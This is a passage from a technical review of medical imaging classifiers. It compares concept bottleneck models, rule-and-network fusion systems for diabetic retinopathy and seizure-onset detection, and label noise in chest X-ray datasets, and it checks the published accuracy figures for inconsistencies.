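Yang and colleagues built ten data sets, five of X-rays and five of skin lesions, in which a confounder predicts the label perfectly during training. If the confounder is age, for example, every X-ray without findings might come from a patient of 30 or younger and every X-ray with findings from a patient of 60 or older. The test set reverses this pairing. Each task has two equally common answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that uses only the confounder scores 100% in-domain and 0% out-of-domain.

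The main baseline is a vision transformer that Yang and colleagues pretrained on the same medical images and then fine-tuned on each task. Another baseline, language-shaped learning (LSL), uses KnoBo's concept labels to adjust the image encoder, moving an image's vector closer to the text of each concept it shows and away from the text of each concept it lacks. A linear layer then diagnoses from all the features of the adjusted encoder. LSL therefore uses the same concept knowledge as KnoBo, but without the bottleneck of 150 scores or the expected signs.

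| Confounder | Transformer, in-domain | Transformer, out-of-domain | LSL, out-of-domain | KnoBo, in-domain | KnoBo, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 74.3% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| X-ray: age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| X-ray: standing or lying | 99.7% | 2.7% | 39.0% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| X-ray: race | 89.4% | 48.2% | 76.4% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| X-ray: source collection | 99.9% | 0.1% | 31.8% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
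| Skin: sex | 92.0% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Skin: age | 95.0% | 61.3% | 66.0% | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: body site | 94.8% | 38.3% | 50.2% | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| Skin: skin colour | 96.9% | 59.2% | 73.1% | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| Skin: hospital | 99.2% | 10.0% | 27.9% | 88.2% | 77.5% |

KnoBo's out-of-domain accuracy on X-rays averages 58.8%, against 17.0% for the transformer. For skin lesions, Yang and colleagues report averages of 70.5% for KnoBo and 47.6% for the transformer. The 70.5% matches KnoBo's average without the hospital shift; all five skin results average 71.9%. In-domain, the transformer is more accurate, with 96.7% against 89.7% on X-rays and 95.6% against 86.0% on skin lesions.

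The transformer scored 99.9% and 0.1% on the two X-ray collections, almost exactly what a model would score if it ignored the disease and identified the collection. Its in-domain lead is therefore no evidence that it recognises disease better. The in-domain figures are also slightly inflated for every method, because Yang and colleagues measured them on the same validation images they used to choose the final version of each model.

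KnoBo is also vulnerable to the confounders. With age reversed, it classifies only 38.8% of the X-rays correctly, which is clearly worse than guessing and 15 points below LSL. Its 45.3% for position is also below chance, though with 300 test images that could be bad luck. On the two X-ray collections, its 52.3% is no better than guessing. Calling KnoBo robust would overstate these results, even though the transformer gets nearly everything wrong.

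Patient position may be a hard case because it changes how the named findings look. The heart casts a larger shadow when the X-ray beam enters from the front, the usual arrangement for patients who can't stand. A classifier for "Is there a visible enlargement of the heart?" will then return "yes" more often for patients lying down, and the diagnostic layer can use its output to infer position.

Hospitals rarely differ by an exact reversal of everything the model relied on, so the benchmark is a stress test and not a forecast. Its two accuracies can still give a rough idea of milder shifts. Suppose a share q of the patients at a new hospital follow the training pattern and the rest follow the reversed one. The expected accuracy is then

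q × in-domain accuracy + (1 − q) × out-of-domain accuracy.

When q is one half, the confounder carries no information about the disease. KnoBo then classifies 74% of X-rays correctly and the transformer 57%, so KnoBo leads by 17 points rather than 42. On skin lesions it leads by 7 points. The transformer becomes more accurate than KnoBo once more than about 86% of X-ray patients, or 72% of skin patients, follow the training pattern. These figures are averages over very different shifts. All the models were also trained on data in which the confounder matched the disease in every case, and the transformer might have relied on the confounder less if the training set had included a few exceptions.

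On the ten ordinary data sets, which Yang and colleagues split at random, the cost of the bottleneck depends on the type of image:

| Method | Ordinary X-rays | Ordinary skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 70.2% | 84.3% |
| Linear layer on frozen features | 73.8% | 82.8% |
| LSL | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| KnoBo | 73.1% | 78.1% |

KnoBo scores almost the same as the transformer on X-rays but six points lower on skin images, and eleven points lower on one of the five skin collections. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on skin images to the smaller set of machine-written descriptions from which the skin concepts were learned. Their overall score ranks KnoBo first for both types of image, but the stress test makes up half of that score. A clinic whose patients resemble the training set would do better with the transformer for skin lesions.

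Yang and colleagues cite work in which retraining only the last layer was enough to overcome spurious correlations on other data sets, but they did not compare their method with this approach on their own data. A hospital that can label a few hundred images without the confounder could retrain the last layer instead, which does not require PubMed.

### Which parts of KnoBo do the work

Yang and colleagues removed the components one at a time. In one run, they replaced the trained concept classifiers with the similarity between an image and a concept's text, as measured by CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with descriptions. In a separate run, they dropped the prior loss.

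| Version | X-ray, in-domain | X-ray, out-of-domain | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, out-of-domain | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| CLIP similarity as concept score | 87.8% | 51.5% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| No prior loss | 91.6% | 48.1% | 73.6% | 69.1% | 78.4% |

On X-rays, the expected signs matter most. Without them, out-of-domain accuracy falls by almost eleven points to below chance, and KnoBo does worse than LSL (55.1%). Using 150 medical concepts, each with its own classifier, therefore did not stop the last layer from exploiting the confounder. Dropping the signs improves in-domain accuracy, so tuning the weight of the prior loss on the validation set would have favoured a weight of zero, as with the penalty in the two-hospital example. KnoBo avoids this by fixing the weight at 1.

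The skin figures are less reliable because the average gaps Yang and colleagues report between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy do not match the averages in the table. Working back from the gaps gives an out-of-domain accuracy of 71.9% for the full model, 72.2% with CLIP similarity and 69.9% without the prior loss. If these figures are right, the trained concept classifiers did not improve robustness on skin lesions, although they raised accuracy on the ordinary skin images by eight points.

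Another baseline, PCBM-h, uses KnoBo's concept list but adds a second path that lets ordinary image features correct the answer. This path can easily reintroduce shortcuts. PCBM-h's out-of-domain accuracy on X-rays is 30.6%, almost the same as the 30.7% of a linear layer on frozen features with no concepts.

The source of the concepts made little difference. Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for concepts without giving it any documents. Averaged over confounded and ordinary X-rays, these prompted concepts reached 72.9%, compared with 73.7% for concepts from PubMed. Concepts from textbooks (72.4%), Wikipedia (72.8%) and StatPearls, a medical reference work (72.7%), did slightly worse than plain prompting. On skin images, all five sources were within half a point of each other. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of medical text, so this experiment compares two ways of obtaining medical knowledge.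 Testing whether the concepts need to be medical at all requires a control with random concepts.

Two medical students rated thirty concepts from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. For X-rays, they found the prompted concepts slightly more relevant than the PubMed ones (3.83 versus 3.70) and easier to verify on the image (3.03 versus 2.77). But each PubMed concept comes with a reference, so a doctor can look up where it came from.

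The students also identified flawed questions. Answering "Can worsening consolidation be observed?" requires two X-rays taken at different times. "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?" is worse, because its answer gives the model the confounder in the body-site experiment, which contrasts lesions on the head with lesions on arms and legs. A bottleneck that includes this question cannot block that shortcut. The question had passed an automatic check that concepts be distinct and visible, and it appeared on one of the five skin lists, though not necessarily the PubMed one.

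KnoBo's overall X-ray score falls only from 73.7% to 72.1% when it uses 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000. Using the more expensive GPT-4 to read the reports does not improve results on X-rays.

### Telling the model which findings matter

KnoBo's signs indicate only whether a finding counts for or against a diagnosis. *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) also includes how important the finding is. For white blood cells, a pathologist looked at ten images of each of five cell types and ranked eleven concepts as high, middle or low in importance. For instance, granule colour is decisive for eosinophils, whose granules are red, while cell shape hardly matters.

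During training, the program deletes one concept at a time and measures how much the predicted probability of cell type k changes:

Δ_kl = |ŷ_k − ŷ_k without concept l|.

The loss then rises by |1 − Δ_kl| for concepts of high importance and by Δ_kl for those of low importance. Taken literally, the first term penalizes the model whenever deleting a single important concept fails to overturn the prediction, so it discourages the model from using one important finding as a back-up for another.

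The test is closer to a real transfer than Yang and colleagues' reversals. Pang and colleagues trained on one collection of blood-cell images and tested on two others with different stains and imaging devices. They did the same with a pair of skin collections. The scores below are averages over six network designs, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms:

| Test collection | Plain bottleneck | With importance ranks |
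|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, same source | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Blood cells, Scirep | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| Blood cells, RaabinWBC | 47.1% | 51.9% |
| Skin, same source | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Skin, DDI | 55.0% | 57.8% |

The importance ranks performed better in all eighteen out-of-domain comparisons, although most of the individual differences are smaller than their margins of error. Random ranks did not reproduce the gain in the one design where Pang and colleagues tried them.

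A concept bottleneck model with eleven clinically chosen concepts lost 53 points on RaabinWBC, and using the pathologist's ranking recovered five of those points. The ranking probably helped so little because it acts on the step from concepts to cell type, while a new stain disrupts the earlier step from image to concepts. A new stain can even change the colour of the granules, the feature that the pathologist ranked highest.

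Pang and colleagues compared their method only with a plain bottleneck, and a conference reviewer objected strongly to this. The baselines did not include an ordinary network, so the study cannot show that a bottleneck of any kind makes blood-cell classifiers more robust. Another reviewer asked why they had not simply constrained the classifier's weights, which is roughly what KnoBo does. Pang and colleagues answered that such constraints tend to work only when the step from concepts to classes is linear.

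### Later work on shifts and interventions

Searches turned up no independent rerun of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, though one may exist. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide less direct evidence on their conclusion, and most suggest that the concept predictor is the weakest part of these models.

The clearest case is a test on coloured digits in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). The task is to tell odd from even numbers. All odd digits are green during training, but at test time the even ones are green. The proposed model uses colour and number as concepts, and a language model helps it to delete the link from colour to the answer. It still failed on the reversed colours, as did every other bottleneck model in the comparison, because the network that reads the concepts from the image had itself learned the false association. Accuracy rose to about 90% only when the researchers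 set the number concept to its true value by hand. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) applies the same idea to radiology.

KnoBo is better protected here because its concept classifiers learn from separate images, but those images have their own confounders. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) points out that, in general, careful automatic labelling of concepts does not reveal which spurious correlations the concept layer picks up from its training images.

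Correcting concepts by hand is also harder in a clinic than with digits. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), interventions on out-of-domain medical images often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve accuracy across data sets. Checking 150 findings per X-ray could also take a doctor as much work as making the diagnosis.

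A concept with a clinical name can still be a shortcut. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker leads and ECG cables. These are easy to see and common in sick patients, so a language model asked for visible signs of illness could well propose them. But they show that a doctor was already worried about the patient, and their association with illness will change wherever doctors monitor patients differently.

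### Information that leaks through the scores

Even a perfect list of concepts does not guarantee that the diagnosis depends on them alone. A concept score is a number between 0 and 1, and its decimals can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it for a single concept as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

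where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Ĉ is the model's score, C the true value of the concept and Y the diagnosis. In words, the score reveals more about the diagnosis than the finding itself does. The same work treats extra paths around the bottleneck, like the one in PCBM-h, as a further form of leakage.

A linear layer can identify the scanner that produced an image by adding up many concept scores, even if the scanner shifts each score only slightly. Suppose one scanner raises every concept score by 0.02, while other differences between images make each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best guess at the scanner is right 54% of the time from one score and 89% of the time from the sum of 150 scores, if the variations are independent.

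Leakage could explain part of KnoBo's trouble with age and position. But Yang and colleagues did not measure it, and a heart that looks larger when patients lie down would produce the same pattern without it.

High concept accuracy does not rule leakage out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and hides the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The label accuracy doesn't suffer, which makes the problem hard to notice. Three kinds of test look for it directly:

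- The LEAK score, from the same work, starts with the concepts that are least related to the label and adds the others one by one. At each step it compares how well the model's scores and the true concept values predict the label. If irrelevant concepts predict the diagnosis with 50% accuracy when their true values are used and with 85% when the model's scores are used, the extra 35 points come from leakage.
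- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels are now meaningless, so a diagnosis that is still more accurate than chance must rest on something else. The same work also replaces the model's scores with the true concept values and checks whether accuracy falls.
- Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the surplus information directly. They validated their measure mainly on synthetic data, where the number of features and concepts strongly affected the leakage.

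*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found no sign of leakage in its proposed model. A label-free bottleneck, which needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly in the same tests because its last layer used class information contained in the continuous scores. KnoBo also needs no such labels and passes on continuous scores, so the shuffling test would be worth running on it.

When a doctor corrects a concept in a leaking model, replacing its score with the true value also removes the hidden information that the last layer relied on. Accuracy can then fall even though the doctor was right, which may be one reason interventions help so unreliably.

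The simplest remedy is to round each concept score to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" bottlenecks, which predict the diagnosis from the rounded values. In the scanner example, a bias of 0.02 then matters only for scores within 0.02 of the cut-off. However, rounding also treats a doubtful opacity at 0.51 the same as an obvious one at 0.99. Other designs give each concept a vector of numbers instead of a single score. This improves accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, but according to the same paper it tends to make leakage worse.

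Rounding does not remove information that the findings legitimately carry. If patients lying down really do have larger heart shadows on their X-rays, the rounded answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" still helps to identify those patients. Rounding also doesn't help when a new stain or scanner pushes scores across the cut-off. In Pang and colleagues' blood-cell images, a red granule that turns purple under another stain would produce a confident wrong answer.

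## Running a rule-based classifier beside a neural network

A concept bottleneck predicts the diagnosis only from the named findings, so it loses any other information in the image. The parallel design keeps an ordinary image network and adds a second classifier that uses only the findings. Each produces a diagnosis, and a further step merges the two. If the classifiers make different mistakes, the merged diagnosis can be better than either, but it can also be worse because the merging step has no reliable way to determine which classifier is more accurate on images from an unfamiliar hospital.

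### How KG-DG grades a retina

*Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* presents KG-DG, a system from the Arizona State University group that later published XAI-MeD. It grades retinal photographs from 0 to 4 in two ways:

- The lesion branch uses YOLOv11, an object-detection network, to draw boxes around lesions. Numbers computed from the boxes, such as the count of exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels), go to a gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees and gives each grade a probability.
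- The image branch is a vision transformer that grades from the pixels. Its main part keeps the weights it learned from everyday photographs, and training adjusts only the last layer.

The lesion branch is only partly rule-based, although it is labelled "symbolic". Clinical guidelines determined which lesions the detector finds, but the boosting model learns from ordinary training labels how to convert lesion counts into grades, without a programmed threshold of 20 haemorrhages per quadrant.

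The team's lesion tests use exudates, two kinds of haemorrhage and cotton-wool spots (pale patches where nerve fibres have lost their blood supply). They omit microaneurysms, which define grade 1, and newly grown vessels, the main sign of grade 4. *A Benchmark for Studying Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), which introduced the lesion-annotated dataset FGADR, reports that lesion distributions alone hardly separate grades 3 and 4, and that new vessels help to tell them apart.

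The detector also needs a lot of expert work. Medical annotators marked lesions on about 500 images to train it, while the competing methods learned from grades alone. The paper does not name the collection these images came from. If some came from APTOS, one of the four test collections, a system "trained on Messidor" would have learned from APTOS images before being tested on that collection.

Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) tested a sister system, *NEURO-GUARD*, with and without lesion annotations. Using a lesion detector trained on 300 annotated images, it reached 84.69% accuracy on APTOS, with training and test images from the same collection. When a language model instead wrote image-processing code to find the lesions without annotations, accuracy was 73.84%. Knowing which lesions to look for therefore did not make up for the lack of annotations.

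KG-DG's lesion branch scores almost the same on APTOS, at 84.65%, compared with 78.40% for a published transformer. Adding retinal vessel measurements lowers its accuracy to 72.52%, which the team attributes to vessel shape varying between sources. However, the accuracies for lesions plus vessels are identical, for all five classifier types, to those in *NEURO-GUARD* for lesions found without annotations, so it is unclear whether the drop came from adding vessels or from finding lesions without annotations.

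The two papers also report different F1 scores for gradient boosting, 0.84 in KG-DG and 0.58 in NEURO-GUARD, at practically the same accuracy. The lower score would mean that the classifier is much less reliable on the rarer grades than its accuracy suggests.

### Merging by confidence

Write s_DL(c) for the probability that the transformer gives to grade c, and s_KL(c) for the lesion branch's probability. KG-DG's simplest rule takes the answer of whichever branch is more confident:

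y = y_DL if max_c s_DL(c) ≥ max_c s_KL(c), and y = y_KL otherwise.

The team lists two variants, one that picks the highest score anywhere and one that first takes the higher of the two scores for each grade. As described, both always give the same answer as the simplest rule, apart from ties. Only the weighted rule is really different:

y = argmax_c (α_DL · s_DL(c) + α_KL · s_KL(c)),

where the team tunes the weights α by experiment.

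Suppose the transformer gives moderate retinopathy 0.70 and severe 0.20, while the lesion branch gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The highest-confidence rule selects "moderate". The weighted rule with α_DL = 0.3 and α_KL = 0.7 gives moderate 0.42 and severe 0.48, so it selects "severe".

A neural network's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains in Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Galappaththige, Kuruppu and Khan (2023) measured the average gap between a transformer's confidence and its accuracy on image collections not used in training. The gap ranged from 17 percentage points on Messidor-2 to 34 on APTOS, where the transformer was right 48.5% of the time. If it was overconfident, as networks usually are, its average confidence on APTOS was about 82%. If the more confident classifier decided each case, the transformer would then usually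 overrule a lesion classifier that was 70% confident and right 70% of the time.

KG-DG's results fit this explanation. When trained on Messidor and tested on APTOS, the transformer scored 49.8% and the lesion branch 74.0%. The highest-confidence rule reached only 52.7%, so it mostly used the worse branch's predictions. The weighted rule reached 74.1%.

### Training on one collection

The KG-DG team trained on each of four public collections in turn and tested on the other three. The table gives the average accuracy on those three. "Ordinary transformer" is the version Galappaththige and colleagues trained without any technique for domain shift, and "best published" is the strongest earlier method in KG-DG's comparison.

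| Training collection | KG-DG's transformer | Lesion branch | Highest confidence | Weighted | Ordinary transformer | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 53.9% | 56.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| Messidor | 57.0% | 67.1% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 51.9% | 55.9% |
| Messidor-2 | 41.1% | 65.2% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| EyePACS | 50.6% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
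| Mean | 50.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 57.1% | 59.8% |

KG-DG's table lists an average of 59.9% for the highest-confidence rule when training on APTOS, but the three results behind that figure average 59.2%. The corrected average reduces the rule's lead over the best published method from 1.3 points to 0.6.

The lesion branch scores higher than the team's transformer in all four rows, but this transformer is weak, probably because most of its weights are frozen. Trained on Messidor-2, it scores 17 points below the ordinary transformer. The lesion branch scores clearly higher than the ordinary transformer when the training collection is Messidor or Messidor-2, and 0.7 points lower when it is APTOS or EyePACS.

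The two Messidor collections are also the smallest, with 1,200 and 1,744 images, compared with 3,662 in APTOS and 88,702 in EyePACS. Lesion counts may therefore help mainly when there are too few graded images to learn from, as the theory of limited data would predict, but four collections are not enough to establish this.

Fusion adds little to the lesion branch. The team's claim to beat earlier methods in three of the four settings depends on using the better fusion rule for each training collection, and the better rule varies between collections. A hospital would have to choose one rule in advance. Either rule, if used for every collection, has a lower mean than the lesion branch alone. The weighted rule is also within one point of the lesion branch in eleven of the twelve tests, which suggests that the tuned weights gave the transformer very little influence.

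In its abstract, KG-DG also credits a step that aligns lesion features across collections. This step has nothing to align when there is only one training collection, and KG-DG reports no run without it.

Accuracy is a questionable measure here because a model can score well and still miss most of the patients who need treatment. According to Galappathththige and colleagues, up to 74% of EyePACS images show no retinopathy, so a program that labels every image healthy would be about 74% accurate. No version of KG-DG reaches that figure on EyePACS.

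### Training on three collections

In the harder-to-interpret test, the team trained on three collections and tested on the fourth. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a general technique for domain shift that uses no medical knowledge. SPSD-ViT is the transformer method that Galappaththige and colleagues proposed. The last column gives the averages printed in the papers.

| Method | APTOS | EyePACS | Messidor | Messidor-2 | Average |
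|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-DG's transformer | 50.1% | 69.4% | 58.1% | 67.1% | 61.18% |
| Lesion branch | 60.7% | 68.5% | 58.7% | 67.7% | 63.67% |
| Both, KG-DG | 53.1% | 72.2% | 51.3% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| IRM | 52.1% | 73.2% | 51.3% | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| SPSD-ViT | 50.0% | 73.6% | 65.2% | 73.3% | 65.5% |
| Both, XAI-MeD | 53.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 75.6% | 67.95% |

On these figures, KG-DG's fusion loses more than the lesion branch gains. On Messidor-2, the two branches score 67.1% and 67.7% separately and 56.2% together. This could happen if each branch is most confident when it is wrong, but it is unusual.

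The fused row is also within one point of the IRM row in every column, and the two rows have the same four error margins and the same printed average, 58.4%. That average is correct for IRM, but the four fused accuracies average 58.2%. The table does not show why the rows are so similar, so the fused result is weak evidence for or against fusion.

The printed averages also overstate the gap between the best published results and an ordinary transformer. Galappaththige and colleagues report an average of 62.5% for one of their ordinary transformers, but its four accuracies average 65.0%, half a point below SPSD-ViT. The lesion branch's columns average 63.9%, slightly below both. KG-DG's comparison lists another ordinary transformer at 65.5%, while the original paper reports 63.6%.

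### XAI-MeD's rule scores and routing

*MedXAI* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the confidence rule with a decision tree that chooses between classifiers. A month later, Urooj and colleagues extended this system into XAI-MeD and added a formal account of the rules. In both systems, GPT-4 writes an explanation only after the diagnosis is final.

XAI-MeD breaks each rule into simple statements, such as "haemorrhages are present". A program gives each statement a degree of satisfaction s_i, and the score of a class is

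S = Σ_i w_i s_i,

with weights w_i that the system optimises. The weighted sum shows how much each finding contributed, but it drops the difference between "and" and "or". Severe retinopathy requires at least one of three findings. If all weights are 1, an image with three doubtful findings at 0.5 each scores 1.5, while one with unmistakable beaded veins and neither of the other findings scores 1.0. The second image satisfies the rule, yet it gets the lower score.

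To decide which classifier to use first, the system looks at how evenly the patients of each class are spread in each classifier's representation. For patient i, the local density λ_i is the average of 1/distance to the nearest patients of the same class. Dividing by the class total gives shares γ_i that add up to 1, and the entropy of class r is

θ_r = −Σ_i γ_i log₂ γ_i.

The imbalance η is the largest class entropy minus the average class entropy. The reduction in η compared with the raw data is called the entropy imbalance gain, and the classifier with the largest gain comes first.

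For example, if there are 1,024 healthy patients and 8 with a rare disease, all evenly spread within their class, the entropies are 10 and 3, so η = 10 − 6.5 = 3.5. If a classifier bunches the healthy patients so that their entropy falls to 9, η becomes 3 and the gain is 0.5. The formula doesn't use distances between healthy and sick patients, so this gain does not mean that the classifier separates them better.

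After the first classifier has sorted the patients, the system computes the Gini index of the group that contains the rare class. The index is 1 − Σ p_i², where p_i is the share of each class in the group. It is 0.18 for a group with 90% of one class and 10% of another, and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. If the index exceeds a set threshold, the system switches to another classifier.

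For retinopathy, the tree uses ten classifiers, with one transformer and one lesion-based model for each grade. A transformer first separates healthy eyes from the rest, and lesion-based models handle grades 2 and 4. The system's highest accuracy is 84%.

Its result with three training collections, 67.95%, is the highest in the table above and nearly ten points above KG-DG's fused result. All three papers report the same figures for the separate branches, apart from rounding, and the same fused accuracy on APTOS. On that collection, the lesion branch alone is still 7.6 points more accurate than the fused system. Routing could explain the improvement on the other collections, but confirming this would require a comparison that changes only the merging rule.

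XAI-MeD reports no separate results for routing with one training collection. Its fused figures in that setting, including the 59.9%, are KG-DG's, taken from the better of the two confidence rules in each row. In the accompanying ablation, Urooj and colleagues describe 66.6%, 66.4% and 72.8% as the averages for the transformer, the lesion branch and the fused model, but these numbers match the EyePACS column of KG-DG's table. The averages over all three test collections are 54.0%, 56.6% and 59.2%.

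The reported gains on rare grades need a similar check. In *MedXAI*, the F1 score rises from 45.2% to 50.1% for grade 3 and from 51.8% to 57.3% for grade 4, relative gains of 10.8% and 10.6%. XAI-MeD starts from the same two values and reports the same two gains, but its final scores are 56.01% and 62.4%, which match the gains added as percentage points. The actual improvement is therefore either about five points or about eleven.

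### Finding where seizures start

XAI-MeD's other application is epilepsy surgery, where doctors need to know which part of the brain starts the seizures (the seizure onset zone). Software splits a functional MRI scan, recorded while the patient rests, into more than 110 patterns of brain activity. Only about five per patient come from the seizure onset zone, and the rest are noise or normal brain networks. An expert usually has to look at all the patterns.

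Here a small image network separates noise from the rest, and a knowledge-based model uses four measurements, including the number of active clusters and whether activity extends into the fluid-filled ventricles. Because there are few seizure patterns, the team adds artificial ones interpolated between real examples. The entropy imbalance gain is 0.22 for the knowledge model and 0.027 for the network, so the knowledge model runs first.

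| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Patterns left for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 46.1% | 48.9% | 10 |
| Expert knowledge alone | 75.0% | 79.5% | 43 |
| Combined | 84.6% | 89.7% | 18 |

This is better evidence than the retinopathy results for combining the branches, because the combined system is clearly more accurate than either branch alone. However, the image network is a weak baseline because it was trained to recognise noise rather than seizure onset.

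Urooj and colleagues trained the combined system at Phoenix Children's Hospital and applied it unchanged to patients from the University of North Carolina, where it was 87.5% accurate. The network's accuracy at recognising noise fell from 80% to 70%, and they conclude that the knowledge model compensated. They do not report the knowledge model's own accuracy in North Carolina, which would test this conclusion directly.

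The results may also come from an earlier system, DeepXSOZ. XAI-MeD labels its diagram of the seizure model "DeepXSOZ", and the KG-DG paper reports that DeepXSOZ gained 38.5% over an image network, which is exactly the difference between 84.6 and 46.1.

### Later and similar designs

Searches find no independent rerun of KG-DG, MedXAI or XAI-MeD. Later work from the same laboratory, *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization* (Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta, 2026), instead puts the lesion knowledge into the prompt of MedGemma, a language model that also takes medical images as input. Accuracy averaged 69.2% over the same twelve retinopathy transfers, about seven percentage points above KG-DG's lesion branch.

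The lesion knowledge may not be responsible for this improvement. Accuracy was 65.0% with all the lesion knowledge included and rose with each deletion in the ablation, up to 73.2% without newly grown vessels, which the detector fails to recognise. The ablation has no version without any lesion knowledge, so MedGemma's own medical training could account for the improvement. For seizure onset, the new system reached F1 scores of 91.0% in North Carolina and 89.0% in Phoenix when trained on the other hospital's data. An earlier knowledge-based system scored 82.3% in North Carolina and 93.8% in Phoenix.

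A test by another group shows that an image network can easily ignore lesion information. In *HierarchiRetina*, Uddin, Farhan and colleagues (2026) gave their grader the photograph along with maps of the vessels and four lesion types. They measured agreement with doctors by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises each error by the square of its distance in grades. A grader that always answered "healthy" would score 0.

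Erasing all the lesion maps or replacing them with another patient's changed kappa by at most 0.0003 on 3,714 validation images. The connection between the maps and the grader had started closed and barely opened during training, so Uddin and colleagues retrained the model with it open, but the grade still did not depend on the maps. They suggest that the photograph may already contain the lesion evidence. The maps were also inaccurate, particularly for microaneurysms. The validation images came from the same collections as the training data, so the maps might matter more under domain shift. Swapping lesion counts between patients would be an equally simple test for XAI-MeD.

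Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, instead removed the separate image path. Their network, LWM, learns 14 visual patterns and grades only from how strongly each appears:

z = α Σ_k w_k x_k, with P(grade > r) = 1/(1 + e^(−(z − θ_r))),

where x_k is the strength of pattern k, the weights w_k are positive and the θ_r are increasing thresholds. LWM needs no lesion annotations. Its clinical knowledge is that healthy eyes should show no lesion patterns and eyes of grade 2 or above should show some.

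LWM reached an average kappa of 0.761 across all six combinations of training on five collections and testing on the sixth. The same type of transformer with ordinary training reached 0.710, and the best of the other methods, which did not include KG-DG, reached 0.725. Dropping the clinical constraint lowered LWM's kappa to 0.737. Replacing the simple sum with a small neural network that received the same 14 numbers lowered it to 0.715. Most of LWM's advantage therefore depended on keeping the last step a simple sum, which is a restriction on the model rather than a medical fact.

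LWM's kappa also fell by only 0.004 on blurred images, compared with 0.053 for the ordinary transformer. But LWM's training includes a step that keeps its outputs stable under blur and noise. Without that step, its kappa fell by 0.081, more than the ordinary transformer's, even though it still graded only from lesion patterns.

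## Ontologies and rules as producers and correctors of noisy labels

The methods described so far take the training labels as given and use medical knowledge to shape the network or its outputs. Researchers also use ontologies and rules to produce labels and to find or repair wrong ones. Rule-based programs labelled the largest public chest X-ray collections and introduced systematic errors. A repair can only work if the knowledge used for it does not lead to the same errors as the labelling program.

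### Labels read from reports

ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, contains 112,120 chest X-rays, and CheXpert, from Stanford, contains 224,316. Programs labelled both sets by extracting findings from the radiologists' written reports. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2019) describes such labellers as expert systems that match keywords using hard-coded rules. CheXpert's labeller marks each of 14 findings as present, absent or uncertain.

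*BoMD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that these programs usually have an F1 score of 80% to 94%. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2018) reports 10% label noise in ChestX-ray14 and describes a systematic error. Reports on patients under treatment still mention pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, so many X-rays with that label show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A network trained on these labels to find pneumothorax therefore also responds to drains.

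Even a program that read every report perfectly would produce labels that do not match the images. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. For consolidation, where fluid or pus fills the air spaces of the lung, the two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on the report labels, with a kappa of 0.94, but agreement between the report labels and the image labels was only about 0.22. Of the 148 X-rays labelled with consolidation from the report, 93 were not labelled with it from the image. The opposite mismatch occurred for atelectasis. The radiologists saw it on 165 images, but 123 of those cases were not confirmed in the reports.

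The image labels are also imperfect. The two radiologists' image labels for atelectasis agreed with a kappa of only 0.15, and unlike whoever wrote the report, the radiologists did not know the patient's history. But the result for consolidation shows that two labellers can agree on nearly everything and still both differ greatly from an expert's reading of the X-ray.

The choice of labels also affects which methods look good. Fytas and colleagues ranked fine-tuned vision-language models by how well they detected atelectasis, once against image labels and once against report labels. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.21, so the best model under one set of labels could easily be mediocre under the other.

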